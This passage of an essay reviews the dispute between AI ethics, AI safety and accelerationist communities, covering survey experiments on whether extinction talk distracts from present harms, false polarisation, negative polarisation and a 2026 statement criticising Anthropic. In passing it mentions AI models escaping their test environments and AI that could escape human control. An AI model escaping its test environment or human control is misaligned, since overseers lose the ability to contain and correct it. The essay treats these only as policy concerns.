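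Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the second version into steps and question each one. One premise is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern about extinction. Even if the talk did attract money, that would not show that it distracted anyone from present harm. They concede that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could cause such distraction. Their objections are weaker against the argument from scarcity, because a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects.

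Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the argument holds for individuals. They ran three preregistered survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British participants in the second study. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

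Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harm, these ratings should have fallen. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

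In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the correction, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people, they found a small, non-significant increase of 0.11. A real effect of 0.42 would probably have shown up again, so the first result was more likely due to chance than to distraction.

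The experiments are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. They are weaker evidence about what happens when resources are scarce, because participants could raise one rating without lowering the other, whereas a research council has to divide a budget. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) more accurately concludes that the findings weigh against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

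Institutions' actions offer mixed evidence for the argument from scarcity. Britain's renamed institute dropped bias and kept catastrophic risk, as the argument would predict, but American state committees wrote mostly about the harms that concern the ethics community. A proper test would track grants and staff. The argument would have the evidence it lacks if foundations that began funding work on extinction cut their spending on fairness more than similar foundations that did not.

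### Overestimating the disagreement

Some of the hostility may come from mistaken beliefs about what the other side thinks. In autumn 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, and Daniel Privitera, who directs a centre on AI risk, warned in TIME of false polarisation, in which people believe a disagreement is deeper than it is. Suppose ethics researchers rate mandatory audits at 9 out of 10 and safety researchers rate them at 7. If the ethics researchers think safety researchers would say 3, the real gap is two points and the perceived gap is six. Bengio and Privitera describe how this mistake can widen the real gap, because people who expect strong opposition toughen their language and their opponents do the same.

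They argue that most people want AI progress, safety and democratic participation, and that policymakers can provide all three. But they give no figures for what the groups believe about one another, so the size of the misperception is unknown. Their proposals also include licences for the laboratories that train the most capable models, which an accelerationist can oppose without misunderstanding the other groups.

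In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) make a similar case about the ethics and safety communities. They think the stereotype of each is false and find considerable goodwill between the two. They also worry about sorting, in which people's opinions on many separate questions line up with their group. Once that happens, someone who mentions bias also seems to reveal a view about extinction, and few people remain who can explain one side to the other.

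Two of their five remedies are organisational. An institution can make different teams responsible for different harms, and researchers from different backgrounds can work on joint projects. Dividing responsibility between teams resolves little if only one of them gets a budget. A third remedy is to test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi later did with the claim about distraction, and a fourth is to give the public a say in decisions such as how developers adjust their models.

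The remaining remedy is for people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when they agree with the other side. A fairness researcher might, for example, endorse a test for deceptive models. This can correct pluralistic ignorance, in which many members of a group privately hold the same view but keep quiet because each believes nobody else does. The endorsement is persuasive because the speaker has no obvious reason to give it. For the same reason, the speaker can lose friends over it. The law professor Kevin Frazier said on a Lawfare podcast that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, became a "litmus test" for membership of the safety community. A researcher who shared the community's fears but thought the bill badly drafted then had a reason to stay silent.

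### Camps that react to each other

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made a related argument in *Turning a Blind Eye* (Foundation for American Innovation, October 2025). He wrote that AI policy was becoming negatively polarised, with accelerationists and the people he calls "safetyists" increasingly choosing their positions by opposing each other. He thought this made political compromise impossible and narrowed what both camps noticed. In his account, safetyists obsessed about accelerationist super PACs, while accelerationists fretted about SB 53, California's transparency law, which he considered mostly harmless and in many ways good. Both gave little scrutiny to defenders of the status quo, who he believes usually drive politics.

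Ball has also argued that many measures against catastrophe would make ordinary products more reliable and help with present harms, such as chatbots that assist teenage suicides. A duty to report serious incidents is a plausible example. Safety researchers would learn when a model escaped its test environment, and ethics researchers would learn about wrongful arrests. Reporting would also cost companies much less than getting a licence. Under negative polarisation, though, each group might reject the duty because of who proposed it.

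Ball's description fits some of what happened in 2025, but he offers examples and no measurements. He is not a neutral observer either. Pirate Wires, a website that republished the essay, introduced Ball (2025) as a piece about little-noticed laws that could "throttle innovation". Some of the fear he criticised turned out to be reasonable, since AI super PACs later spent heavily on the 2026 elections. The bipartisan Obernolte-Trahan draft suggests that compromise was difficult but possible.

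Ball, who opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, is himself a fairly good example of a surprising validator. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described himself as a "regulation sceptic and techno-optimist" who nevertheless worries about where AI is heading. He objects to most regulation mainly because it could lock society into the bad outcome its supporters hope to avoid. He disagrees with those supporters about means, and his different positions on the two bills suggest that evidence about particular laws could change his mind.

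### A statement that crossed the lines

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of people signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They objected that Anthropic is racing to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, even though the company warns that such AI "could concentrate power and escape human control". They also accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and concluded that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which led the effort, had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

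Signatories from the safety community included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded a company that evaluates AI systems for harm, and Torres, who lists opposition to TESCREAL as an occupation, also signed. Other signatories were Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who founded effective accelerationism, and the programmer George Hotz. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

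The signatories could agree partly because the wording suits different complaints. They say that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can read as an objection to rules that shut out smaller competitors. Constantin reports that the Center for AI Safety has the opposite complaint, that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills. The signatories do share a fear of concentrated power, which Toner and others had already found on both sides of the debate. But the statement contains no policy beyond rejecting one company's ambitions, and opposing the same company gives them little basis for drafting a law together.

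The statement is better evidence that the framing describes people badly. If attitudes to AI lay on a single line from safety to innovation, Soares and Verdon would be near opposite ends, with Anthropic somewhere between, and it would be odd for them to unite against Anthropic. Their uniting makes sense if both also care about who should hold power over AI.

The safety community also disagrees about Anthropic. The post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* describes two camps. One thinks superintelligence is coming anyway, so its own company or country should build it first. The other thinks nobody should race to build it. Members of both camps signed a 2023 warning about extinction, but they split over the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which none of the heads of the American frontier laboratories agreed to sign.

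*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wants to start a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete to be safer. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he has no confident answer about whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology more safely than a rival would. But he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. The two camps therefore agree that safety matters but disagree about Anthropic's case for competing.

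### Which came first

The safety and ethics communities grew out of different disciplines, so the safety-versus-innovation framing probably did not cause the division between them. Roytburg and Miller trace safety research to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and a technical agenda from 2016, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. When hiring software rejects women, a safety researcher is likely to ask whether the developer gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective serves, and whether the employer's past hiring was fair. Some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a model. Separate conferences, departments and funding keep the groups apart.

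The dates support this explanation. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2016 warning in Nature, seven years before the pause letter, as an early form of the distraction argument. The framing also gives safety and ethics researchers a common opponent, which should, if anything, bring them closer together. But it may have worsened the division by making "safety" look like a single cause with one budget, so that each community sees the other as a competitor for that budget.

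The framing more plausibly shaped the division with accelerationists. Effective accelerationism spread as a response to calls for caution, and its supporters define themselves largely by what they oppose. But older disagreements would remain without the framing. People who distrust central control were arguing with supporters of precaution long before large language models existed, and the two sides' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ enormously. Fights over particular bills then seem to have hardened the division, as Frazier's remark about SB 1047 suggests.

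Better evidence could separate these causes. Roytburg and Miller pool the years from 2020 to 2025, but calculating cross-field collaboration for each year from about 2015 would show whether it was always rare or fell after the arguments of 2023. Any fall would appear a year or so later, because papers take time to publish. Surveys could measure real and false polarisation separately by asking members of all three communities what they think of a dozen policies and what they expect the other two communities to think.

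Researchers could test the effect of the framing by showing members of each community the same proposal, such as a duty to report serious incidents. They would describe it at random as a limit on innovation, a safety rule or a way to make products more reliable, and name either a safety group or an accelerationist as its sponsor. If support changed with the description but not with the sponsor, the framing would be causing much of the harm. If support changed only with the sponsor, the problem would be group loyalty, and a better description of the policy would help little.
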